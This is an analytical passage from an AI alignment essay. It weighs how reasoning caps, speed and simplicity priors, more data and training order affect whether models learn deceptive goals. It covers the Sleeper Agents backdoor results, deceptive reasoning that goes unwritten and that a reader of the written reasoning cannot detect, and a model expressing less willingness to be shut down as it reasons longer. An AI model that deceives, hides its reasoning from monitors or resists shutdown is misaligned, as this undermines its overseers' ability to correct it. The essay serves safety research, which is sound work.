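Developers can cap how much reasoning a model writes for each input without changing the network. But as Sheffield and colleagues note, developers can also train a model to do in a single forward pass what used to take several written steps, without making the pass deeper. A model under a tight cap might therefore keep reasoning deceptively without writing it down.

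A length penalty applies to every written step, even on easy tasks. Hubinger expects this kind of pressure to make deception depend on the input. A model would skip the extra reasoning that deception requires when it could reach the answer in a few steps, but might still be deceptive on inputs that need long reasoning anyway. Tests on easy tasks would then make the penalty look more effective than it is.

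The penalty lowers the reward for longer reasoning, so a deceptive model that writes more reasoning than an honest one gets less reward. A resulting drop in deceptive models is consistent with all three arguments, so the experiment would show whether the penalty works, but not which account of inductive bias is right.

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews several proposals for finding the fastest model that can do a task. One is to start with a very low limit and raise it until performance is acceptable. This works only if the increments are small enough. In the example where the direct, pointer and deceptive goals take 100, 105 and 120 steps, raising the limit from 75 to 125 makes all three possible at once. Another proposal is to reward the network for answering from an early layer. This penalizes depth gradually, but a model could still do its deceptive reasoning in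 the early layers.

### The double descent objection

Even if run-time limits discourage deception, they may make models generalise less well. Hubinger's main evidence is double descent, in which a network's error on new data often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the network gets larger. The peak is near the smallest size at which the network can fit all its training data. *Deep Double Descent* (2019) shows such a curve for image classifiers trained on photographs with 15% label noise (some of the labels were randomised). Hubinger uses a similar curve for translation models. He argues that choosing the fastest model that fits the data means choosing the smallest, which is the one at the peak. He therefore expects developers who want good generalisation to select less for speed and more for simplicity.

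But the image experiment varied the width of the layers and not their number. Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for the serial depth of a standard transformer, which shows how little width matters:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\log_2 d + \log_2 S + 17)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is their width and $S$ is the length of the text in tokens. With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is $60 \times (48 + 17 + 17)$, or 4,920 steps. Doubling the width raises the depth by about 5%, to 5,160, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

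*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* likewise suggests measuring speed by depth rather than size. It adds that many combinations of width and depth perform about equally well, so developers might be able to use shallower networks without losing much performance. This answers Hubinger's objection if the speed argument concerns serial steps, but the objection still has some force if the argument concerns total operations, because narrower networks perform fewer of them. Even so, a network that can barely fit randomised labels has little capacity left for anything else, and a speed prior that allowed a few training errors would not necessarily favour that network.

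Asked whether eliminating double descent would make him more optimistic about speed, Hubinger said he treats double descent as evidence about inductive bias, not as the problem itself. He also predicted that the peak would disappear if researchers made models available in order of simplicity instead of size, because the first model to fit the data would also generalise best. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) argues that Bayesian estimators can show double descent too, so the peak need not come from anything specific to SGD.

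### Depth in randomly sampled networks

Pakman and colleagues tested depth as well as width when they compared SGD with random sampling. They added one layer with 324 weights to their standard network, which increased the total by only about 0.4%. The table gives the percentage of new images that each network classified correctly.

| Images and number of training examples | Random sampling, standard | Random sampling, deeper | SGD, standard | SGD, deeper |
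|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 30 | 28.5 | 29.5 | 55.9 | 46.2 |
| Digits, 300 | 66.6 | 70.5 | 78.3 | 77.0 |
| Digits, 600 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 81.7 | 80.0 |
| Clothing, 30 | 31.7 | 32.4 | 56.3 | 49.9 |
| Clothing, 300 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 69.4 | 67.6 |
| Clothing, 600 | 67.3 | 65.6 | 75.7 | 72.4 |

The extra layer improved random sampling in three comparisons and made it worse in the other three. Pakman and colleagues say that Peleg and Hein found a negative effect overall.

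SGD and gradient descent on the whole training set at once both did worse with the extra layer in all six comparisons. In these networks, depth therefore affected training more consistently than it affected volume. The extra layer also narrowed the gap between SGD and random sampling in five of the six comparisons, while extra width had usually widened it. But SGD's results for the deeper network varied by as much as ten percentage points between runs. All of these figures also measure accuracy, so they don't show whether depth gives one goal more volume than another.

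### Depth when two rules fit the data

The closest existing tests of how depth affects which solution a network learns come from grammar. Suppose a network learns to form questions from pairs like "The dog will sleep" and "Will the dog sleep?". It could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "The dog that can bark will sleep", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Can the dog that bark will sleep?".

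*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) reports that, on two datasets, deeper transformers were better at following the structure of sentences, but only up to a certain depth, after which they got worse. If the structural rule takes more serial steps, the speed and simplicity arguments can both explain the improvement, because shallow networks may have too few layers to compute that rule. Neither argument explains the decline, and weight norms don't either, since they rose steadily with depth.

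Results differed on other data. In one experiment from *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), transformers did not learn the structural rule at any depth, and those with more than four layers began to show no preference for either rule.

A more recent experiment fits the idea of a ceiling better. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) compares transformers with one and two attention blocks, each pair trained on the same artificial grammar. On some grammars, the two did equally well early in training, but the shallower network then stalled while the deeper one reached the lowest possible loss. On sparser grammars, the second block made almost no difference. This is what one would expect if a limit on depth has no effect until it excludes a solution. But the experiment measured how well the networks learned a grammar, and did not test which solution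 they learn when two fit the data equally well.

### Sleeper Agents

The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* bears on whether deception needs written reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024, and to behave well otherwise. Some of the models also learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers before they answered. After standard safety training, the misbehaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deception. It persisted even in models trained to give the same answers without the written reasoning.

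If the misbehaviour had depended on that reasoning, it should have disappeared when the reasoning did. The result suggests that acting deceptively can take much less computation at run time than working out, from a long-term goal, that deception is worthwhile. The model may have stored the conclusion in its weights, which would reduce the number of steps but increase the description length. It may also have learned to do some of the reasoning within a single pass. In either case, a cap on written reasoning alone would not have prevented the behaviour.

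The researchers deliberately put the misbehaviour into the models, so they showed that safety training can fail to remove it, but not that ordinary training would select it. Recognising a year in a prompt also takes far less computation than judging whether an opportunity to escape is real. The effect of model size is hard to interpret because larger models usually also know more.

### Experiments that vary reasoning length

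More recent experiments have varied how long trained models reason and measured behaviour related to their goals. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues asked models questions such as whether they were okay with being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. As Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers expressing willingness to be switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For OpenAI's o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71–72%. Gema and colleagues found mostly flat or noisy trends on their other safety tests.

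In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up, such as losing a raise by admitting that a colleague did the work. Models that had to answer at once favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. When told to reason first, for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, they generally became more honest the longer they reasoned.

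This looks like the opposite of what the speed argument would suggest, as if deception took less thought than honesty, but the amount of computation may matter less than the disturbance that reasoning causes. Rewording the question, or adding noise to a model's internal values, also changed deceptive answers to honest ones far more often than the reverse. Yuan and colleagues conclude that deceptive answers are less stable, so almost any disturbance, including a long stretch of reasoning, tends to change them. The written reasoning was also a poor guide to deceptive decisions. A second model that read it could predict honest answers about 97% of the time, but did no better than chance on deceptive ones.

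Both experiments changed how long a finished model reasoned, but the speed argument is about limits applied during training. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate the effect of such a limit on which goal a model learns. To do so, researchers could train copies of one model under different limits, on a task with two equally rewarded solutions, one of which has a shorter description but takes more steps. They would then test every copy under the same generous limit, so that any difference in behaviour had to come from training. If a copy trained under a tight limit switched to the slower solution once it was allowed enough steps, the tight limit would have kept it from using that solution but not from learning it.

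## Training for longer and on more data

A developer can also keep the same network and train it for longer. The extra training can consist of more steps on the same examples, new examples of the same kind, or a further stage on a different task.

If training worked exactly like Bayesian learning, extra steps on the same examples would change nothing once the network had settled, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the data. Grokking shows that networks can take a very long time to settle, so a change of goal after many extra steps would mostly be evidence about how slowly SGD settles. New examples change the posterior, and the simplicity, speed and volume arguments predict different rates of change. Adding a further stage of training also fixes the order of the examples, and none of the three arguments accounts for that order.

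### How the odds change with more examples

Suppose training works like Bayesian learning, and each candidate goal corresponds to a region of parameter space around some best setting of the weights. After $n$ examples, Bayes' rule has multiplied the prior probability of each setting by $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is its average loss per example in nats. If a setting's loss is higher than the best in its region by $c$, its probability is multiplied by $e^{-nc}$ relative to that of the best setting. This factor is about 0.37 when $c$ is $1/n$ and about 0.00005 when $c$ is $10/n$, so only settings within roughly $1/n$ of the best loss remain probable.

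With $n$ training examples, the volume within a tolerance of $1/n$ is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. Increasing $n$ from $10^4$ to $10^6$ therefore shrinks the volume by a factor of $10^{10}$ if $\lambda$ is 5 and $10^{20}$ if $\lambda$ is 10. If two goals have these coefficients, the extra data multiplies the odds in favor of the goal with the lower one by $10^{10}$, adding about 23 nats to the log odds.

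Including the difference in loss and a constant $b$ for each goal, the log-odds of goal $A$ over goal $B$ are

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n + (b_A - b_B)$$

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) uses the same approximation to find the number of examples at which the ranking of two solutions reverses, and assumes that the constants come mainly from the prior over weights.

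A description-length prior in a fixed language contributes only a constant, $(K_B - K_A)\ln 2$, where $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the goals' description lengths in bits. Volume contributes the term in $\log n$ and part of the constant. A speed cost contributes a term in $n$ if the extra computation slightly lowers the reward on each example. If SGD instead has its own bias towards short chains of reasoning, that bias belongs in the prior and contributes a constant.

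Carlsmith's two readings of the simplicity argument also differ in how more data affects the advantage of a short goal. If a short goal helps by freeing parameters that the network can use to get more reward, its advantage grows with $n$, but if simplicity is an extra criterion, the advantage stays the same however much data the developer adds.

The table shows the log-odds, in nats, that three invented advantages would each give a goal.

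| Examples | Description 50 bits shorter | Learning coefficient lower by 5 | Loss lower by 0.0001 nats per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 34.7 | 46.1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 34.7 | 57.6 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 34.7 | 69.1 | 100 |

From the first row to the last, the description-length advantage stays the same, the volume advantage grows by 23 nats, and the loss advantage grows by 99 nats. If one goal has the lower coefficient and its rival has the lower loss, the first goal is ahead until about 670,000 examples, when the rival takes the lead. If the first goal also has the shorter description, the rival takes the lead at about 1.04 million examples.

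If deceptive reasoning reduces reward at all, enough data should make the deceptive goal improbable. But the linear term includes differences in reward from any cause. A model that has learned a slightly wrong version of the training objective loses reward on some examples, while a deceptive model that works out the objective correctly does not. More data would then favour the deceptive model over the slightly wrong one.

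Extra levels made no difference in the earlier CoinRun calculation because each goal was a single fixed rule. But in a network, many settings of the weights produce the same goal with slightly different behavior, and new examples rule out some of those settings even when they don't distinguish between the goals.

An experimenter could look for these growth rates in a stand-in task by training many networks on each amount of data and plotting the log-odds of the two solutions. The gaps would have to be small, because at 46 nats nobody would ever see the rarer solution. If the coefficients differed by 0.5, going from $10^4$ to $10^6$ examples would multiply the odds of the favored solution by ten, so if half of the networks learned it from $10^4$ examples, about 91% would learn it from $10^6$.

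### Assumptions

The formula holds for large $n$, and *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* treats how large $n$ must be as an empirical question. The full formula in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* has a further term in $\log \log n$, which can matter when two coefficients are close. In Filan's interview, Murfet said that the constant from the prior was not negligible at the values of $n$ used in the superposition experiments. He speculated that this constant might explain why the size of the starting weights affects what a network learns, since a constant can favour one region over another for a long time before the $\log n$ term outweighs it.

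The derivation also treats weights as continuous, but computers store them with limited precision. Once $1/n$ is smaller than the smallest change in loss that the stored weights can produce, new examples can't rule out any more settings within a region, so the logarithmic term stops growing.

The largest assumption is that SGD behaves like Bayesian learning. Murfet thinks this is more plausible for some pairs of solutions than for others. If two solutions are close together in parameter space and differ in how they handle one additional feature of the data, SGD may well reach the one the posterior favours. If they are far apart, the result depends on the whole course of training, and the comparison with Bayesian learning is much harder to justify. Nobody knows whether a direct goal and a deceptive one are close together or far apart. They would be close if a model could switch between them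 by changing a few pointers, and far apart if each goal came with its own skills and rules of thumb.

### A simplicity prior that charges for precision

Description length gives a constant only if the description stays the same as the data grow. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) studied a description that gets longer. They imagined a sender who first transmits a network and then uses its predictions to compress the data. Rounding the weights too coarsely worsens the predictions and lengthens the compressed data, while sending them too precisely wastes bits on digits that make no difference. The best compromise allows an error in the predictions proportional to $1/n$, so more data justify a more precise description.

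In the simplest case, changing a weight by $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\delta^2$. The sender must then specify the weight to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which takes $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$ bits. Going from $10^4$ to $10^6$ examples means specifying it to the nearest thousandth instead of the nearest hundredth, which takes about 3.3 more bits. A goal that uses ten fewer weights of this kind therefore gains about 33 bits, or 23 nats. Each such weight adds ½ to the learning coefficient, so this equals the gain from a coefficient gap of 5.

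Urdshals and colleagues proved that such a code exists for networks in general, including those with many redundant weights, and that the extra length is $\lambda \log n$ plus smaller terms. They did this by giving shorter codes to networks that fill more of parameter space, so their measure of simplicity is volume expressed in bits. They also estimated learning coefficients for Pythia language models and found that models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by rounding the weights, the relation was close to linear over much of training.

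If a simplicity argument uses this measure, it makes the same prediction as the volume argument, however much data is added. A simplicity argument that counts bits in a fixed programming language still makes a different prediction, but anyone who favours it has to choose the language before seeing the results.

### An agent that outgrows its first goal

The volume experiments described so far compared networks by how well they generalised. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) estimates learning coefficients for agents that pursued different goals. The paper first extends the formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the amount by which an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The proof covers environments where actions have predictable results, but not most environments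 with random outcomes.

They then trained agents to move a mouse to a piece of cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of levels and in a random square in the rest. The agents typically went through three stages. At first they moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Later they headed for the top-left corner, taking a route through the cheese if it lay on the way. Eventually they went straight to the cheese. The changes between stages were fairly sudden. The estimated learning coefficient, averaged over 25 agents, rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third, while regret fell.

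An agent in the second stage has a goal much like "go right" in CoinRun. If a developer stopped training there, the agent would ignore most cheese placed outside the corner. More training fixed this, as the formula predicts when the intended goal has the higher coefficient but the lower regret. When the cheese was always in the corner, the two goals earned the same reward, and agents learned only to go to the corner.

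The researchers also varied how much reward an agent lost by taking longer to reach the cheese. When delay reduced the reward less, agents took longer to reach the second stage, and with some settings they skipped it. The formula implies that a smaller gap in regret delays a change of solution. But a smaller gap also weakens the gradient, so a theory of SGD that doesn't involve volume would predict the same delay.

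The estimates also fell gradually in the second half of the final stage, although the agents' behaviour and regret hardly changed. This suggests that SGD kept moving towards settings with more volume around them after the reward had levelled off. If so, longer training could bring finished networks closer to what the volume argument predicts by changing how they represent their goals, even when their behaviour stays the same. Elliott and colleagues stress that they don't know how many examples $n$ a given number of training steps corresponds to.

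### Random sampling catches up with gradient descent

Whether the volume argument predicts the results of training also depends on the amount of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and found that SGD did better than random sampling. Yang and colleagues used far more and found that typical networks often did as well or better. Pakman and colleagues studied amounts in between, using 30, 300 and 600 images of digits or clothing, with equal numbers from each of ten classes.

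The researchers estimated the number of weight settings with each combination of training and test accuracy (the "density of states", a term from physics) instead of drawing random weights until a network fit the data. Every weight was either 1 or −1, so their standard network had $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings.

Their method takes a random walk through these settings, flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps an estimate $g$ of how many settings have each combination of accuracies, and accepts a move with probability

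$$\min\left(1, \frac{g(\text{old})}{g(\text{new})}\right)$$

At each step the method multiplies the estimate for the current combination by a factor greater than one, which makes the walk less likely to return there. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, it reduces the factor and repeats the process until the estimates stop changing. Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks in parallel, each covering part of the range of accuracies, and let neighbouring walks swap networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

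The peak of the density among networks with perfect training accuracy shows how well a typical random solution generalises. The table shows how many percentage points higher test accuracy was for networks trained by gradient descent on the whole training set at once (GD) or by SGD.

| Images and network | GD, 30 examples | GD, 300 | GD, 600 | SGD, 30 examples | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
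| Digits, standard | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| Digits, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Digits, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Clothing, standard | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Clothing, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Clothing, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

The advantage of training shrank in all twelve comparisons from 30 to 300 examples. From 300 to 600 examples, it shrank in eight and grew in four, three of which used SGD. The four increases and several of the decreases were smaller than the typical variation between training runs, so they may be noise. The evidence that the advantage shrinks is therefore much stronger below 300 examples than above.

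The peaks also got narrower as the training set grew. With 30 examples, networks with perfect training accuracy varied a good deal in how well they generalised, and gradient descent found ones that generalised unusually well. With 600, the networks varied less, so gradient descent had less room to improve on a typical one. This fits the close match between SGD and random sampling that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images.

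Volume thus seems to be a better guide when the data already rule out most of the alternatives, but that may not help much with goals. In these experiments, the test images were of the same kind as the training images, so each new example also narrowed down what a network could do on the test. More CoinRun levels with the coin on the far right would not rule out either "get the coin" or "go right". Probably only the examples on which the goals lead to different behaviour matter, and for a direct and a deceptive goal there could be almost none, even in an enormous dataset. If so, the relevant comparison is the one with the fewest examples, where volume predicted the results of training worst.

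The networks' weights could also take fewer values than those of most networks in use. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because two methods can produce networks that make the same number of mistakes but on different images.

### Goals that persist

Further stages of training raise a different problem for arguments that compare only finished solutions. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of all the examples, and the product is the same in any order. These arguments therefore predict the same mix of goals whether a network learns task 1 before or after task 2. Brown and Young tested this prediction in maze experiments.

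Each agent moved through randomly generated mazes of eight by eight squares. It earned 1 point for reaching a goal object and lost 0.1 for every other move. The twelve goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of all twelve agents on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave the 108 agents in the main analysis. They trained another 190 agents with a second object present that earned no reward, for a total of 298.

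Each stage lasted three million steps. Afterwards, every agent ran 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs of objects. The objects included one colour and two shapes that no agent had seen as a goal. Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between the objects in these pairs, but they mostly did. The researchers used the rating system for chess players to score each object for each agent, fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

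Crosses affected the agents' preferences most and black affected them least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature earned any reward in the second stage. This pattern held across the two-stage agents.

The order of training mattered when the two goals shared a feature. When an agent trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross, its preference for red got stronger, but its preference for crosses ended up much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross.

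Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises those values until the goal object is valuable enough. As an invented example, suppose the goal object must reach a value of 2 and training raises both of its features equally. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1 because it is red, so training on it adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross. In the opposite order, cross ends up with a value of 1 and diamond with 0.5. If the two goals share no features, such as a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features end up at 1 in either order. The agents also showed no strong effects of order in such cases.

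In this model, a longer second stage would not remove the earlier preferences. Once the new goal object is valuable enough, the gradient is zero, so further training does not lower the old values. Weight decay might lower them slowly, just as it could make a deceptive goal drift.

Brown and Young measured the overall effect of order by fitting a more detailed version of the model to all 298 agents and comparing it with simpler alternatives. A version that ignored the order of the stages achieved 99% of the full model's improvement over random guessing, and one that used only the last stage achieved 76%. When they fitted the models to single-stage agents and tested them on two-stage agents, these figures fell to 91% and 59%. Order hardly mattered for goals without a shared feature, so the average understates its effect in the cases where it did matter. Brown and Young also suspect that their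 model does not fully capture the effect of order.

These results count against simplicity, speed and volume arguments. Reversing the two stages changes how strongly the agent prefers crosses, but not how many bits that preference takes to specify, how much computation it needs, or what share of parameter space produces it. Treating the last stage as the only relevant data doesn't rescue the arguments, because the first stage still has an effect. The two orders do not give exactly the same data, since a reinforcement learning agent's own actions determine what it experiences, but this difference seems too small to explain why a repeated feature so consistently weakened the learning of a new one. The experiment used one type of network and one random start for each training sequence, so the averages over many sequences are more reliable than any single case.

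If language models learn goals in a similar way, the goals a model already has could matter more than either description length or volume. If a model gets nearly all of the available reward by pursuing a concept of helpfulness it learned at an earlier stage of training, further training would do little to move it towards any other goal, even a simpler one. The same would be true of a model that acquired a deceptive goal first.

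### The timing of examples and the learning schedule

Order can also matter within a single stage. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to predict the features of animals and plants. Early in training, the example of a dog improved the network's predictions about sparrows, because the network was learning to tell animals from plants. Later the same example made these predictions worse, because the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. When the researchers removed an example for only a short period, the effect was largest if the example's estimated influence was at its peak during that period. They measured the effect on the network's errors, not on which of several equally good solutions it learned.

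Zhang and colleagues' study of emergent misalignment provides the best evidence that training details matter little. They tried 29 learning-rate schedules, which set the size of the training steps over time. The step size fell smoothly in some schedules and rose and fell repeatedly in others, and the length of the initial warm-up varied. All the runs started from the same 32-billion-parameter language model, used the same risky financial advice, and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

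Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss also behaved better on unrelated questions. Such a pair could mean that one schedule had led to a different solution, in which the model learned the bad advice without misbehaving more broadly. On a set of 24 questions, the largest such difference in behaviour was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more questions, it was only about 1.5 to 4 points, so most of the apparent difference came from using too few questions. On the largest set of harmful questions, training loss predicted behaviour well, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.84 for two ways of scoring the answers, and runs with lower loss on the bad advice tended to behave worse elsewhere.

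We would expect this result if the schedule affects how far training gets but not which solution it approaches. However, Zhang and colleagues note that the runs might have reached different solutions that all produce broad misbehavior. They also tested schedules on only one model and one dataset, with about 300 steps per run. Their finding is compatible with Brown and Young's, because a schedule changes the size of the steps, whereas Brown and Young changed which goal an agent learned first.

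*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the pretraining data of small models trained on artificial tasks. The share of that data showing the misaligned way of doing the tasks ranged from 32.5% to 100%. The models went through 15,000 steps of pretraining and 3,000 steps of alignment training, and then learned to misbehave on one narrow task. For an easy task, the share had little effect on how widely the misbehaviour later spread. For a harder one, the spread seemed to depend on the share. Early training may therefore matter most when the later stage would struggle to teach the behaviour by itself. However, models with different pretraining had also seen different data, and a prediction based on a prior could take that difference into account.

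## Whether a changed prior can absorb any result

The maze agents kept preferences from their first goal, which arguments about finished solutions do not predict. A defender could still explain the result by treating the agents' weights after the first stage as the prior for the second. This may even be the right description. But if defenders can choose a prior after seeing the results, they can explain any result, and no experiment can count for or against the argument.

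### What each argument leaves open

The simplicity, speed and volume arguments make definite predictions only once somebody has settled several choices.

| Argument | Choices it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | The language; whether to describe the goal alone or the whole network; how strongly training favours short descriptions |
| Speed | The unit (serial steps, total operations or written tokens); average or maximum; a linear or logarithmic penalty; the exchange rate |
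| Volume | The distribution of weights; the tolerance; the inputs on which to compare behaviour |

Carlsmith calls discussions of simplicity "often problematically vague", and experiments still do not show which measure of simplicity training follows. Joar Skalse points out in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that networks favour functions that are simple by many different measures. For fully connected networks, Skalse guesses that the right measure is close to the complexity of the logic circuit that computes the function.

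All three arguments also need a rule for deciding which behaviour counts as having a goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in mazes where opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests. In test levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, agents that had rarely seen such levels tended to collect more keys than they could use. The researchers found it hard to define the goal behind this, so they measured how many keys an agent carried on average. The behaviour fits both "collect keys" and "open chests, but stock up on keys first".

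In another of their mazes, the agent had to reach a piece of cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. Some trained agents found the cheese in most other places but had "blind spots" where they missed it. A researcher who counts an agent as seeking cheese if it reaches the cheese in 60% of positions will report more cheese-seekers than one who requires 95%.

### How a language reverses a preference

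The two candidate goals from CoinRun, "go right" and "get the coin", can be written in either of two invented languages. Language A, which is for describing movements, has a 3-bit word for "right" but takes 12 bits to describe a coin as a small, round, yellow object. Language B, which is for listing objects, has a 3-bit word for "coin" but takes 12 bits to explain which direction is right. If every extra bit halves a goal's probability, "go right" is $2^9$, or 512, times as probable as "get the coin" under A, and the ratio is reversed under B.

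Neither language is strange, and nine bits is a small difference when reasonable languages may differ by hundreds. Someone who had seen agents run past the coin could choose A and say that the simplicity argument had predicted this behavior. After the later experiment, in which agents trained with scattered coins went for coins anywhere, they could switch to B and say the same about that result.

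### What flexibility costs

Suppose an experiment has four possible outcomes. One version of an argument fixes all its choices in advance. It gives a probability of 0.8 to the outcome that then occurs, and divides the other 0.2 equally among the remaining three. A flexible version has a setting with four values, each of which favours a different outcome just as strongly. If its defenders have no reason to prefer one value beforehand, they have to average over all four:

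$$\tfrac14 \times 0.8 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac{0.2}{3} = 0.25$$

The evidence therefore favours the fixed version by $0.8/0.25$, or 3.2 to 1. Someone who thought the two versions equally likely before the experiment should now give the fixed one a probability of about 0.76. Choosing the flexible version's best value afterwards, and so crediting it with a probability of 0.8 too, would ignore the three values that would have failed. Any other outcome would have favoured the flexible version by 3.75 to 1.

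Now suppose that each value of the setting also favours a different outcome in a second experiment. After the first experiment, Bayes' rule gives the successful value a probability of 0.8. If the defenders carry this over, the flexible version gives the matching outcome of the second experiment a probability of

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{0.2}{3} \approx 0.65$$

If that outcome occurs, the fixed version's lead grows only from 3.2:1 to about 3.9:1. The lead can never exceed 4:1, however many experiments turn out the same way, because the flexible version assigned the right value a probability of a quarter from the start. If the defenders instead choose the setting again for each experiment, the flexible version assigns each result a probability of only 0.25. The fixed version then leads by about 10:1 after two experiments and 105:1 after four.

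Fitting a setting with four possible values thus carries a penalty of at most two bits, provided people don't change the setting afterward. A free choice among $2^{300}$ languages could carry a penalty of 300 bits, which would take a very long run of successful predictions to offset.

### Refinements and rescues

Fitting a parameter to one intervention is harmless if the fitted value then predicts the next. Take a stand-in task with a fast solution and a slow one, and suppose that the slow solution has a description 6 bits shorter but takes 10 extra steps. If 20% of trained networks learn it, the odds are 1 to 4, or −2 in base-2 logarithms. With a linear penalty of $g$ bits per step,

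$$6 - 10g = -2$$

so $g$ is 0.8. The experimenters then redesign the task so that the slow solution takes only 5 extra steps. The same rate predicts $6 - 4 = 2$, which means odds of 4 to 1, so 80% of networks should now learn the slow solution.

If about 80% do, fitting the rate was a refinement. If only half do, a defender could say that the rate is 1.2 bits per step in the new task, but that would be a rescue unless they could also explain why the rate changed and predict it for a third task. Levin's logarithmic penalty has no rate to adjust. If the fast solution takes 100 steps, the penalty predicts that about 98% of networks will learn the slow solution in the original task, so a result of 20% would already count heavily against it.

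The volume hypothesis has an adjustment of this kind for different optimisers. Adam and similar optimisers often generalise worse than SGD. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that these optimisers partly undo the uneven way in which the parameter-function map spreads functions over parameter space, so simple functions lose some of their advantage. Researchers already knew about the gap, so explaining it adds little support for the hypothesis. But the explanation also implies that natural gradient descent, which undoes the unevenness more fully, should generalise worse still. An experimenter could check whether the mix of goals shifts in the same order, from SGD to Adam to natural gradient descent.

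By the same standard, treating the maze agents' weights after the first stage as a new prior would be a refinement if someone estimated, before the second stage, how much volume each preference had around those weights.

Some people who use these arguments treat them only as rough guides. Carlsmith, for example, gives simplicity arguments little independent weight. A rough guide can help people decide which possibilities deserve attention, and vagueness matters less for that purpose. But a correct prediction is only weak evidence for such a guide. If the guide raises an outcome's probability from 0.25 to 0.3, the outcome favors the guide by only 1.2 to 1. Someone who defends a prior as a rough guide when it fails cannot then use it to forecast deception or safety with confidence.

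### The dispute over singular learning theory

Critics have made a related complaint about singular learning theory, the source of the learning coefficient. According to Skalse, the prior over the weights and the parameter-function map together determine the inductive bias of a Bayesian learner with adjustable weights. The theory's main results hold for almost any prior and any sufficiently smooth map, so on their own they can't show which functions a particular network will favour.

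Skalse's example is a learner with 15 weights that fits polynomials of degree four or less. Skalse argues that in this learner, a complicated polynomial can have a lower learning coefficient than a simple one that fits the same data. The learner would then generalise badly from small amounts of data while satisfying all the theory's assumptions. It would generalise well with unlimited data, but older statistical theory already explains that.

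Murfet answered in the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He was not sure which polynomial had the lower coefficient in the original version of the example, but agreed that someone could build a learner of this kind. He explained that the coefficient measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting of the weights within a given model, which is different from a function's complexity in the abstract. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a network with far more weights than it seems to need can generalise at all. Why real networks do generalise on natural data is a separate question, which he agreed is unsolved. The theory reduces it to the question of why such networks have low learning coefficients on such data, and low values of a second quantity, the singular fluctuation.

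Skalse accepted that the reduction was useful, called the polynomial example pathological, and thought that a low coefficient almost certainly goes with simplicity in real networks. The two therefore agreed on nearly all the mathematics but disagreed about where to look for an explanation. Skalse preferred to study the parameter-function map directly.

Foré replied in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* that Skalse's preferred approach could count as part of singular learning theory, because it also concerns how models of this type learn. That is a reasonable way to define a research field, but if the theory includes both approaches, evidence for one over the other neither supports nor undermines the theory, and only a more specific claim can be tested.

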